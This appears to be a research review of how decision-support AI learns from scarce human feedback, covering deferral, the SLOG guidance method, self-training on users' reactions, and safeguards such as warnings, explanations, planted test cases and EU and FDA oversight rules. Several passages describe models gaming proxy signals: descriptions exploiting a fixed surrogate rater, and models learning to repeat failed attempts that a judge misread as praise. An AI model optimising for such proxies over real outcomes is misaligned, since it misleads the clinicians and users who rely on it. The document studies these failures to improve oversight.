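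User complaints are a poor substitute for outcomes, however many a developer collects. They can reveal a kind of error that nobody had noticed, but a nurse who never learns that a language model's advice was wrong has no reason to complain. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients choose to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

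## Can a model learn to support decisions from a few human ratings?

In simulated tests, a model that learned from ratings of earlier decisions wrote descriptions of chest X-rays that led to slightly better diagnoses. But the smallest set of ratings tested covered more than a thousand cases, and a computer program made nearly all the decisions. The one doctor who tried the descriptions identified more real findings with them but also many more false ones. Learning from users' everyday reactions takes less effort but is riskier, because people often thank a model for a wrong answer. In a simulated customer-service job where customers couldn't check the work, 80% of the conversations that the models learned from were failures.

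### Deferring a case or guiding a person

A system that learns to defer decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes the rule it should follow. If all errors count equally, the system should pass on a case with known facts x when

P(the person is right | x) > P(the model's best answer is right | x).

If the model is 97% sure of a drug dose and nurses get such doses right 90% of the time, the model should decide. The nurse should decide when the model is only 60% sure about a rash that nurses identify correctly 75% of the time. She may do better partly because she can see things missing from x.

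Learning this rule requires feedback on both the model and the person, but the system's own choices can limit the feedback it gets. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that receives human feedback late, and only on the cases it passed to a person. Its mistakes on the cases it kept stay hidden, as with the selective labels in the previous section.

Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, propose an alternative to deferral called learning to guide, in which the model describes what matters for the decision and the person always decides. They object that deferral leaves people without help on the hardest cases, and that people tend to accept whatever the machine has decided. The second objection applies only if a person still looks at the machine's decisions. Under strict deferral nobody does, which is a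 different danger.

The objection about hard cases has some support. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. Ordinary deferral was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also choose to show the radiologist the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%. A version that knew only which disease was in question did just as well, so the system had mainly learned who was better at which disease. The study had to pool the radiologists' readings into one imaginary expert, so the result may not hold for any single radiologist.

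### How SLOG learns from ratings

Banerjee and colleagues' method is called SLOG, for "surrogate-based learning to guide". It has four steps:

1. Start with a model that can already describe images, such as one trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports.
2. Collect decisions that people make with its descriptions, and rate each decision against a known answer or by asking another expert.
3. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict these ratings from the image and the description.
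4. Have the first model describe many unrated images, and adjust it so that the surrogate predicts better decisions.

The last step minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = CE(γ, D_train) − λ · average of σᵢ(x, z) over all images in D_tune and all d decisions.

The first part keeps the descriptions close to what experts write. D_train is a set of images with expert reports, and CE, the cross-entropy, is high when the model γ gives a low probability to the expert's words. Without this part, the model might learn to write text that gets a high score from the surrogate but doesn't describe the image.

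The second part rewards descriptions that should lead to good decisions. D_tune is the larger set of unrated images, x is an image, and z is a numerical representation of the model's description. σᵢ is the surrogate's predicted rating for decision i, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The minus sign means a higher predicted rating lowers the loss.

The number λ sets how much the predicted ratings count. If λ is 10, raising the average predicted rating by 0.02 counts as much as lowering the cross-entropy by 0.2. If λ is zero, the method becomes ordinary tuning on expert reports, which makes a useful comparison.

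### What the tests found

Banerjee and colleagues first used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The decisions were six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained one large red sphere or one green object. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true positives found):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

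Average F1 was 94.4% with the original model, 94.7% with ordinary tuning and 96.9% with SLOG, so the ratings account for about two points of the gain. No person took part; a classifier made the decisions SLOG learned from, and a program that searched the descriptions for key phrases made those in the final test. The ratings covered the whole dataset, so this test shows the method can work when ratings are plentiful.

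The X-ray task was closer to the problem of scarce feedback. The decisions were whether each of 14 labels applied, mostly diseases and injuries, and the researchers assumed that correct labels existed for only 10% of the training data. A classifier again stood in for the doctor. These are the average F1 scores for three models built to write X-ray reports:

| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | SLOG |
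|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 16.7% | 18.3% | 19.3% |
| R2GenCMN | 17.5% | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| R2GenMamba | 13.4% | 16.2% | 18.7% |

SLOG beat ordinary tuning by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so chance in training may explain some of the difference. The scores are also low in absolute terms. With all three models, the simulated doctor detected no fractures, whichever version wrote the description.

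The researchers then gave R2GenCMN fewer ratings. Ratings for 1% of the training data produced about half of the full gain over ordinary tuning, with an average F1 of 19.7%. Ratings for 5% produced nearly all of the gain, with an average F1 of 20.1%.

But 1% of this dataset is at least 1,250 X-ray reports, each with up to 14 ratings. At the rate assumed in the previous section, the nurse would need about ten years to collect that many outcomes, and a hundred nurses pooling theirs would need about five weeks. The method also relied on about 125,000 existing radiologist reports and further labelled cases to choose λ. A clinic that wants advice on fevers may have no such archive.

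The March 2026 revision of the paper includes a test with a real lung specialist with three years' experience. The doctor read descriptions of the same 55 cases from SLOG and from the ordinarily tuned R2GenCMN, in random order and without knowing which model had written each one.

| | Ordinary tuning | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels found, out of 100 | 36 | 46 |
| False labels | 108 | 143 |
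| F1 over all decisions | 29.5% | 31.8% |

With SLOG, the doctor therefore found ten more correct labels but also chose 35 more false ones. Banerjee and colleagues point out that in medicine, false alarms are often treated as less risky than missed disease. That is reasonable for a dangerous condition, but a false finding can send a patient to a distant hospital for a scan. The doctor never judged the cases without a description, so the test can't show whether either model was better than no help.

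### Does guidance prevent automation bias?

Banerjee and colleagues write that learning to guide prevents automation bias "by construction", because a person makes every decision. But a description is automated output too, and people can accept it as uncritically as a recommendation. If the nurse reads "no signs of meningitis", she may stop looking for them even though the model didn't recommend sending the patient home.

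Describing a case is also close to deciding it in SLOG's own tests. An X-ray report that mentions fluid around the lung nearly states the diagnosis. The training rewards any text that leads to the right decision, whether it helps the reader think or just states the answer.

The paper accepts that the model may write untrue statements. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025), which shares authors with it, warns that fluent false text can easily lead to automation bias. Even true descriptions involve choices about what to include, and *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems are therefore not neutral.

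*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how guidance might hide real findings from the decision-maker. In its system, a filter picks out possible findings in an X-ray, and a model writes arguments for and against each one. The arguments improved the decisions of two language models playing the doctor, but the filter had already removed an average of 43% of the real findings, so the simulated doctors never reviewed them.

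Nine of the 500 test X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the filter flagged eight of them. After reading the arguments, both simulated doctors rejected all eight. Without the arguments, one doctor had accepted two of the eight. The filter had also flagged about 300 X-rays that did not show a collapsed lung, so rejecting most of its flags made sense, but the arguments didn't help the doctors pick out the real cases.

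Experiments with people partly support the claim. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 954 people read summaries of mental health crises and chose between medical help and the police. Some saw output from a language model that the researchers had trained to be biased. When the model recommended an action, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high if the man in crisis was African-American or Muslim. When it only flagged a risk of violence, neither clinicians nor the other participants showed this bias. But flags from an unbiased model influenced clinicians, so a description can still affect decisions.

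*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that less direct advice gave no such protection. The study tested 228 critical care physicians with an AI that was not a language model. Some physicians saw only a list of treatments to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, these physicians chose listed treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for physicians without advice. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made better decisions than those who saw the list, although the recommendations were often poor.

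A description also does not always help. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 trauma providers did not make clearly better decisions with a summary of the patient's condition than without one, but they did better when the display added recommendations. Learning to guide therefore ensures that a person makes the decision, but not that they decide independently or well.

One response is to learn when to show information at all. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing it as

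value(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is the expected harm from errors without the information and r₁ is the expected harm with it. If nurses misjudge a kind of case 20% of the time alone and 25% of the time after reading a description, the value is −0.05 and the system should show nothing. Estimating this takes decisions both with and without the information, along with the right answers, so it requires exactly the kind of feedback that is scarce.

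### What predicted ratings leave out

SLOG saves effort by replacing most human ratings with the surrogate's predictions, but a surrogate can be accurate on average and still score a worse description higher. Suppose a cautious description leads to the right decision 80% of the time and a confident one 70% of the time, but the surrogate predicts 78% and 85%. Tuning will then favour the confident description, making decisions worse even as predicted quality rises. Keeping the text close to radiologists' reports won't prevent this if radiologists also write confidently.

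In the X-ray tests, decisions improved along with the predicted ratings, but a larger gain in ratings did not reliably mean a larger improvement in decisions. Compared with ordinary tuning, SLOG raised R2Gen's average predicted rating from 0.39 to 0.44, yet R2Gen's decisions improved the least. The largest improvement in decisions was for R2GenMamba, whose rating rose only from 2.11 to 2.12. The ratings are not on a common scale and there were only three models, so this mismatch suggests a possible fault but does not prove one.

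A rating of a decision also reflects both the quality of the description and the difficulty of the case. A doctor may diagnose an obvious fracture despite a useless description, which then gets a high rating. During tuning, only the description can change. If the surrogate has learned only which X-rays are easy, its prediction stays the same regardless of the description, so the second part of the loss gives the model no training signal.

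Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, describes an earlier design that guards against some of these problems. The person rates new descriptions in every round, and the surrogate is retrained on those ratings. The later version keeps the surrogate fixed while the model's writing changes, so if the new descriptions exploit a weakness in the surrogate, no new human rating will reveal it. The X-ray tests may understate this risk, because the surrogate only had to predict the mistakes of a classifier with the same design, and a doctor's mistakes may be much harder to predict.

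### Learning from users' reactions

Once people are using a model, their replies offer a free substitute for ratings. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a small language model that learned from its own work every night, with a judge choosing which of the day's attempts it should learn to repeat. The study covered 127 simulated runs of up to a year, mostly in an online shop where the model had to find and buy what a user asked for.

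The model started at about 13 to 15 points out of 100. Its later scores depended heavily on the judge:

| What the judge used | Average score on day 14 | Later average |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model's own opinion of its work | 27 | – |
| The model's own opinion, plus the user's words | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| A separate program that read the user's reaction | 23 | – |
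| An improved version of that program | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| No learning | 14 | – |

A model that judged its own work improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain. In three of the five runs judged by a separate program, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. The program had counted polite goodbyes as praise, so the model learned to repeat attempts that ended without a purchase. For example, one simulated user who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left.

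The improved program first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of goodbyes and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open, since some runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

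Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know whether the answer was right. Kongsilp tested this in a customer-service simulation where customers couldn't see the company's records. Before any learning, customers in the retail tasks clearly approved after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so the odds of success were about eight times higher given approval. In the airline tasks, they approved after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval indicated that success was less likely, possibly because the right response to some airline requests was to refuse them. A nurse might similarly thank a model for reassurance and be annoyed by correct advice to send a patient to a distant hospital.

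Silence is no better as a signal, because a nurse who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will stay silent equally often after both. Training a model to treat silence as success would reinforce its wrong answers as strongly as its right ones.

In the customer-service runs, the improved program read the customers' thanks correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

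All the users in this study were simulated, and the models were far smaller than those people usually ask for advice. In the shop, nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase rather than choosing better products. The exact rates of decline may therefore not carry over to advice on diagnoses or train routes. The limit on what a user's thanks can show should still apply, because it depends on what the user knows, not the model's size.

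Correct feedback that covers only some kinds of work can also make a model worse at other kinds. When the larger customer-service model learned only from true successes, about three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telephone problems, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. A medical model that learned mainly from patients referred to hospital might likewise get worse at advising on patients who are sent home.

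## Which safeguards work when feedback is scarce?

Physicians in Lahore received language-model advice that was wrong in half of the cases, and they made better diagnoses when it came with ratings from three other models. Tools that let people compare an answer with something they already understand have also helped. Written explanations have improved decisions in some experiments and increased over-reliance in others. Requiring a person to review every answer achieves little if that person has no time to check.

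Most of these measures don't tell people whether earlier advice was right. They supply something else that can help a person judge the advice:

| Measure | What stands in for missing outcomes | Extra time for the user | Effect on the use of good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from other models | A second opinion | Seconds | Unclear |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | An independent judgement | That of an unaided decision | Probably lowers it |
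| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | Seconds | Depends on whether the estimate is accurate |
| Explanations | Reasoning to check | Reading time | Raised it in one study, lowered it in another |
| Back-translation and similar checks | A version the user can judge | Reading time | Raised it in one study |
| Questions instead of recommendations | The user's own reasoning | Time to answer | No recommendation to use |
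| Test cases | Artificial outcomes | Time for the extra cases | Lowers it if the tests contain too many errors |

### Warnings based on other models' ratings

The Lahore group that had measured the harm from flawed advice later tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

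Physicians were randomly assigned to two groups. The first saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The second also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

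The trial's abstract gives a single average for all six cases, so it doesn't show how the warnings affected physicians when the advice was right and when it was wrong. If the warnings helped only where the advice was wrong, physicians gained about 15 points on each of those cases. But the warnings may also have made physicians doubt right advice. If physicians lost 4 points on each case where the advice was right, they must have gained about 19 on each case where it was wrong.

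The difference matters because most models in real use are wrong much less than half the time. If a model is wrong in one case in ten, warnings that don't impair people's use of sound advice would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, while warnings that lower scores on sound cases by 4 points would reduce the average by about 1.7. The second kind might still be worthwhile if the flawed cases were the dangerous ones.

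The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it can't show which part worked. The case-by-case rating seems more likely to have worked, because a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which three recommendations are wrong.

The warnings may also become less effective with use. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, describes an experiment in which 47 people guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help. Over-reliance on the AI rose over the 50 tasks, even among people who did them in ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour. The Lahore physicians saw only six cases, so their results don't show whether the warnings would keep working over a longer series.

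### When the rating models make the same mistake

Ratings from other models can replace outcome feedback only if those models detect the adviser's errors. Suppose the model advising the nurse gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the rating models mark 95% of the right answers green. If they also mark 10% of the wrong answers green, 865 answers are green and ten of those are wrong. If the rating models instead share half of the adviser's errors, about 50 of the 905 green answers are wrong, and a nurse who stops checking green answers would miss about five times as many errors.

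Planted errors are probably an easy test of this safeguard. The Lahore researchers put the mistakes into the advice, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may be more likely to share mistakes that nobody planted. In the test of incomplete medical questions described earlier, language-model judges accepted many answers that a human panel found inappropriate.

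Averaging the ratings can also hide a useful disagreement. If two models rate an answer at 95% and the third rates it at 20%, the average is 70%, which looks like mild doubt. Displaying all three ratings would show the nurse that one model strongly disagrees, although she would still have to find out whether that model was right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some systems show their advice only after the user has entered an answer. Zhang calls this a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Zhang concludes that such designs can reduce over-reliance but that users dislike them. Most of the research behind this conclusion used AI other than language models.

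People who answer before seeing the model's answer have an independent judgement to compare with it. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, people without feedback could partly judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them. Agreement is a much weaker clue if the adviser has already influenced their opinion.

There is little evidence on whether it helps people to decide before seeing a language model's advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. But no group used the chatbot from the start, so the gain may have come from the chatbot's advice rather than from ranking the diagnoses first. The Nigerian health workers described earlier also drafted their care plans first, and the doctors on site saw little or no improvement after the advice. Neither study randomly varied whether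 people decided before or after seeing the advice.

People may also hold on to wrong first answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research on diagnostic aids in which early suggestions improved accuracy, but suggestions made after physicians had formed a hypothesis had little effect. Deciding first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice.

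The nurse can type "flu" in seconds before the model's answer appears. But she first has to examine the patient and reach a view without help, so the model can no longer save her that time. Spending that time is reasonable in safety-critical work, but the traveller may see little point in working out her own route before asking for one.

### Showing confidence or a track record

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six additions to an AI's advice on meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, choosing first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the additions, such as the AI's confidence or a chart of its past performance.

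With the suggestions alone, people corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers when the AI was right, but abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers when it was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose from about 65% to 68%, because the AI was right on more than three-quarters of the questions.

Seeing the AI's confidence alongside an estimate of their own made people more accurate (p = 0.004). They were also more selective in following right suggestions. The chart of past performance had a weaker effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.092), and people who saw it still tended to follow wrong suggestions.

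However, only 18 people tested each addition, and no group looked at the questions a third time without an addition, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about whether the performance chart or a set of questions reduced trust, so its finer comparisons are unreliable.

A track record requires known outcomes, which the nurse lacks. A model can state its confidence without them, but someone needs outcomes to check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Zhang warns that AI systems are often wrong with high confidence. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI because they found out after every round whether it was right.

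Expressions of doubt in ordinary language have a similar limit. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. That helps if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. Otherwise, people may reject sound advice because the model habitually hedges. In the search experiment described earlier, coloured warnings helped partly because the researchers had chosen errors where the model's confidence was low.

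### Explanations

An explanation lets people check the reasoning when they can't check the result. Some of the best evidence comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 scored 12.2 points higher than those without a model (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A bare answer and a ranked list of diagnoses produced much smaller gains.

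GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists more by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses than by helping them recognise errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the standard answer, which gives limited support to the paper's suggestion that the reasoning helped them recognise errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%, although an advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

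The ranked list was more dangerous. Radiologists chose its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. The paper suggests that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so people stop considering others. A nurse who sees flu, malaria and three other plausible illnesses may be less likely to think of meningitis.

Step-by-step explanations averaged about 189 words, three times as long as the standard answers, and they don't help in every setting. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions about tutoring decisions and found that written reasoning made people follow wrong suggestions more often. Highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect.

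The difficulty of the decision may explain some of this disagreement. In another of Zhang's experiments, 200 people guessed professions from biographies, and some saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations reduced over-reliance when the decision was easy but not when it was hard. People who know little about a subject most need help, but they also have trouble judging an explanation.

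### Checking an answer against something familiar

Some tools help users judge answers that they otherwise couldn't. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested this with English speakers who knew little Spanish. The 72 participants included in the analysis each decided whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour, first without help and then with one of four aids.

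One aid highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish, and another gave a language model's assessment of the translation. A third was back-translation, in which a program translates the Spanish back into English so the user can compare the result with the original. The fourth was a table of questions that a language model wrote about the text, with the model's answers from the original and from the back-translation.

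| Aid | Right before | Right after | Helpful switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Language model's assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 18.9% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 7.8% |

Ki and colleagues report an 18.7% gain from back-translation, which is a relative increase equal to 11.3 percentage points. The model's written assessment led to as many helpful switches as back-translation or the question table, but nearly twice as many harmful ones.

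The assessment also made people too suspicious of good translations. It led them to reject 31 they had first accepted and to accept only 24 they had first rejected. With back-translation, they rejected 10 they had first accepted and accepted 31 they had first rejected. Back-translation gave people text in familiar English, and this made them better at recognising good translations as well as bad ones.

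People using these aids still missed many problems. Even with the question table, they judged about 31% of the unsafe translations safe to share. The errors were also artificial. Back-translation can fail because the second translation may repair an error or introduce a new one.

A similar check for the nurse would show the relevant line of her treatment manual beside the model's recommended dose. The traveller could compare the proposed connection with the railway's timetable. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations made people rely on the model more. Both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which could be a problem if the user has left out an important fact.

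### Questions and hints instead of recommendations

If a system recommends nothing, people can't follow a wrong recommendation. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested such an assistant in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options by uncovering one fact at a time and taking notes. A language model summarised the notes on request, then asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know.

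People decided more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would help. Short summaries seemed to help them combine the facts efficiently, while detailed ones encouraged them to look further. But the participants could uncover relevant facts by clicking, whereas the nurse has to know which signs to look for. If she never checked for a stiff neck, a summary of her notes won't include it.

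Questions can also take effort without improving decisions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, questions meant to prompt reflection on the AI's suggestion did not clearly raise accuracy (p = 0.302), and people rated them less easy and less useful than written explanations. *Is That Clear?* cites a more favourable result, in which questions that prompted people to reason about a language model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

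Zhang compared recommendations with hints in a study of 32 professional pilots, using an AI aid that was not a language model. The pilots flew three simulated flights and had to choose an airport for an emergency landing or other diversion. In one scenario, the aid's data made Hanover look like the best choice, but the aid did not account for heavy traffic there.

Pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover far more often than pilots who saw only a table of airport data. Pilots who received continuous hints about problems at nearby airports chose it less often than those who received recommendations, but more often than those who saw only the table. Even partial advice can therefore draw attention away from what the system has missed.

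The recommendations didn't save time compared with the hints. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), the paper on this study, explains that reviewing the system's proposals used up the time pilots had gained. In one scenario, pilots who had hints throughout the flight and then received a recommendation decided faster, because the recommendation confirmed a plan they already had. A language model could similarly help the nurse collect and organise the facts before it suggested what to do.

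### Test cases with known answers

A clinic could give the nurse feedback that her daily work doesn't provide. It could mix invented patients, or past patients with a confirmed diagnosis, into her work and tell her the answer afterwards. Unlike hospital reports, these cases can include patients she would send home, so they avoid the problem of selective labels.

Test cases could save a lot of time. In the earlier example, the nurse needed about 430 real decisions to recognise the less accurate model. Doing so with test cases would take 21, which a clinic could run in a day. For rare infections, about four test cases could replace around 1,450 real decisions.

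The clinic could also plant wrong advice in some cases to measure how often the nurse notices. If one case in 20 contained a planted error and she saw ten patients a day, she would see ten planted errors in about four weeks. If she caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate would run from about 26% to 88%. If ten nurses together caught 60 of 100 errors, the interval for their combined rate would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but the clinic would learn little about any one nurse.

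Feedback from tests can teach people the wrong level of trust. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of real cases, but a clinic deliberately adds errors to half of the advice it uses as tests. If a nurse learns the outcomes of equal numbers of tests and real cases, the model will seem to be wrong about 28% of the time. She should therefore keep separate records for tests and real cases, and her clinic should tell her that it has added errors to the tests.

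Too much correct advice is also a risk. In Jones and colleagues' study, students followed a reliable adviser's first error. The mammogram study that Sánchez reviews gave ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, to establish the system's credibility. It had no group without those ten, so it can't show how much they contributed to the later errors.

The language-model trials described here used planted errors only to measure over-reliance. They did not test whether regular practice with planted errors reduces it, so the case for this safeguard rests on statistics and on experiments in which people learned from immediate feedback. Written tests also leave out much of a real consultation. They can show whether the nurse spots a wrong answer about a stiff neck, but not whether she would have examined the patient's neck.

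### What the law asks of the human checker

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives recommendations for human decisions.

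These rules do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amendment to the Act on 24 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), high-risk obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The later date would usually apply to a decision aid that counts as a medical device. Advice about train routes is not on the high-risk list.

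A separate duty to support staff's knowledge of AI still applies in the meantime. But the trained physicians' results in the earlier Lahore trial suggest that knowledge alone may not protect people.

US law takes a different approach and exempts some decision aids from medical-device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, explains which aids are exempt in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that this version replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions in a 2016 law. Among other things, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on them.

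This is a condition for avoiding regulation and does not require the nurse to check anything. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the FDA now also intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

JD Supra's legal commentary *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its guidance on whether software merely supports a professional. Another JD Supra commentary, *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, says that the guidance still warns of automation bias and that software for time-critical decisions remains regulated. Both can be right if the FDA now treats these concerns as part of the condition about independent review.

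### Does mandatory human review help?

The main argument for requiring human review is that a person may have information the model lacks. The nurse can see that her patient is confused or holding his neck stiffly, even if nobody has entered those signs in the record. Imperfect checking can also prevent serious harm. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught about half of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared. Without their review, all of those threats would have got through.

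A reviewer without time or feedback may simply approve the model's output. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept output without properly checking it when a task demands more time or mental effort than they can give. Lower trust doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

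A reviewer can also introduce errors. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and a nurse who reviews its answers corrects 25 of these errors but wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 right answers. She adds 38 errors, so the total rises from 50 to 63. Her review still reduces harm if the errors she prevents are, on average, more than about 1.5 times as serious as those she adds. That seems likely if she mostly catches missed emergencies and her own errors are mostly unnecessary referrals.

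Mandatory review is easiest to justify where mistakes are dangerous and the reviewer can examine the patient or consult another source. It is a much weaker safeguard if she sees only the model's answer and has a few seconds to approve it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a clinic could name a reviewer without knowing whether she catches any. The clinic could measure the share she catches by planting test cases with known errors, even if it never learned what happened to most of its patients.
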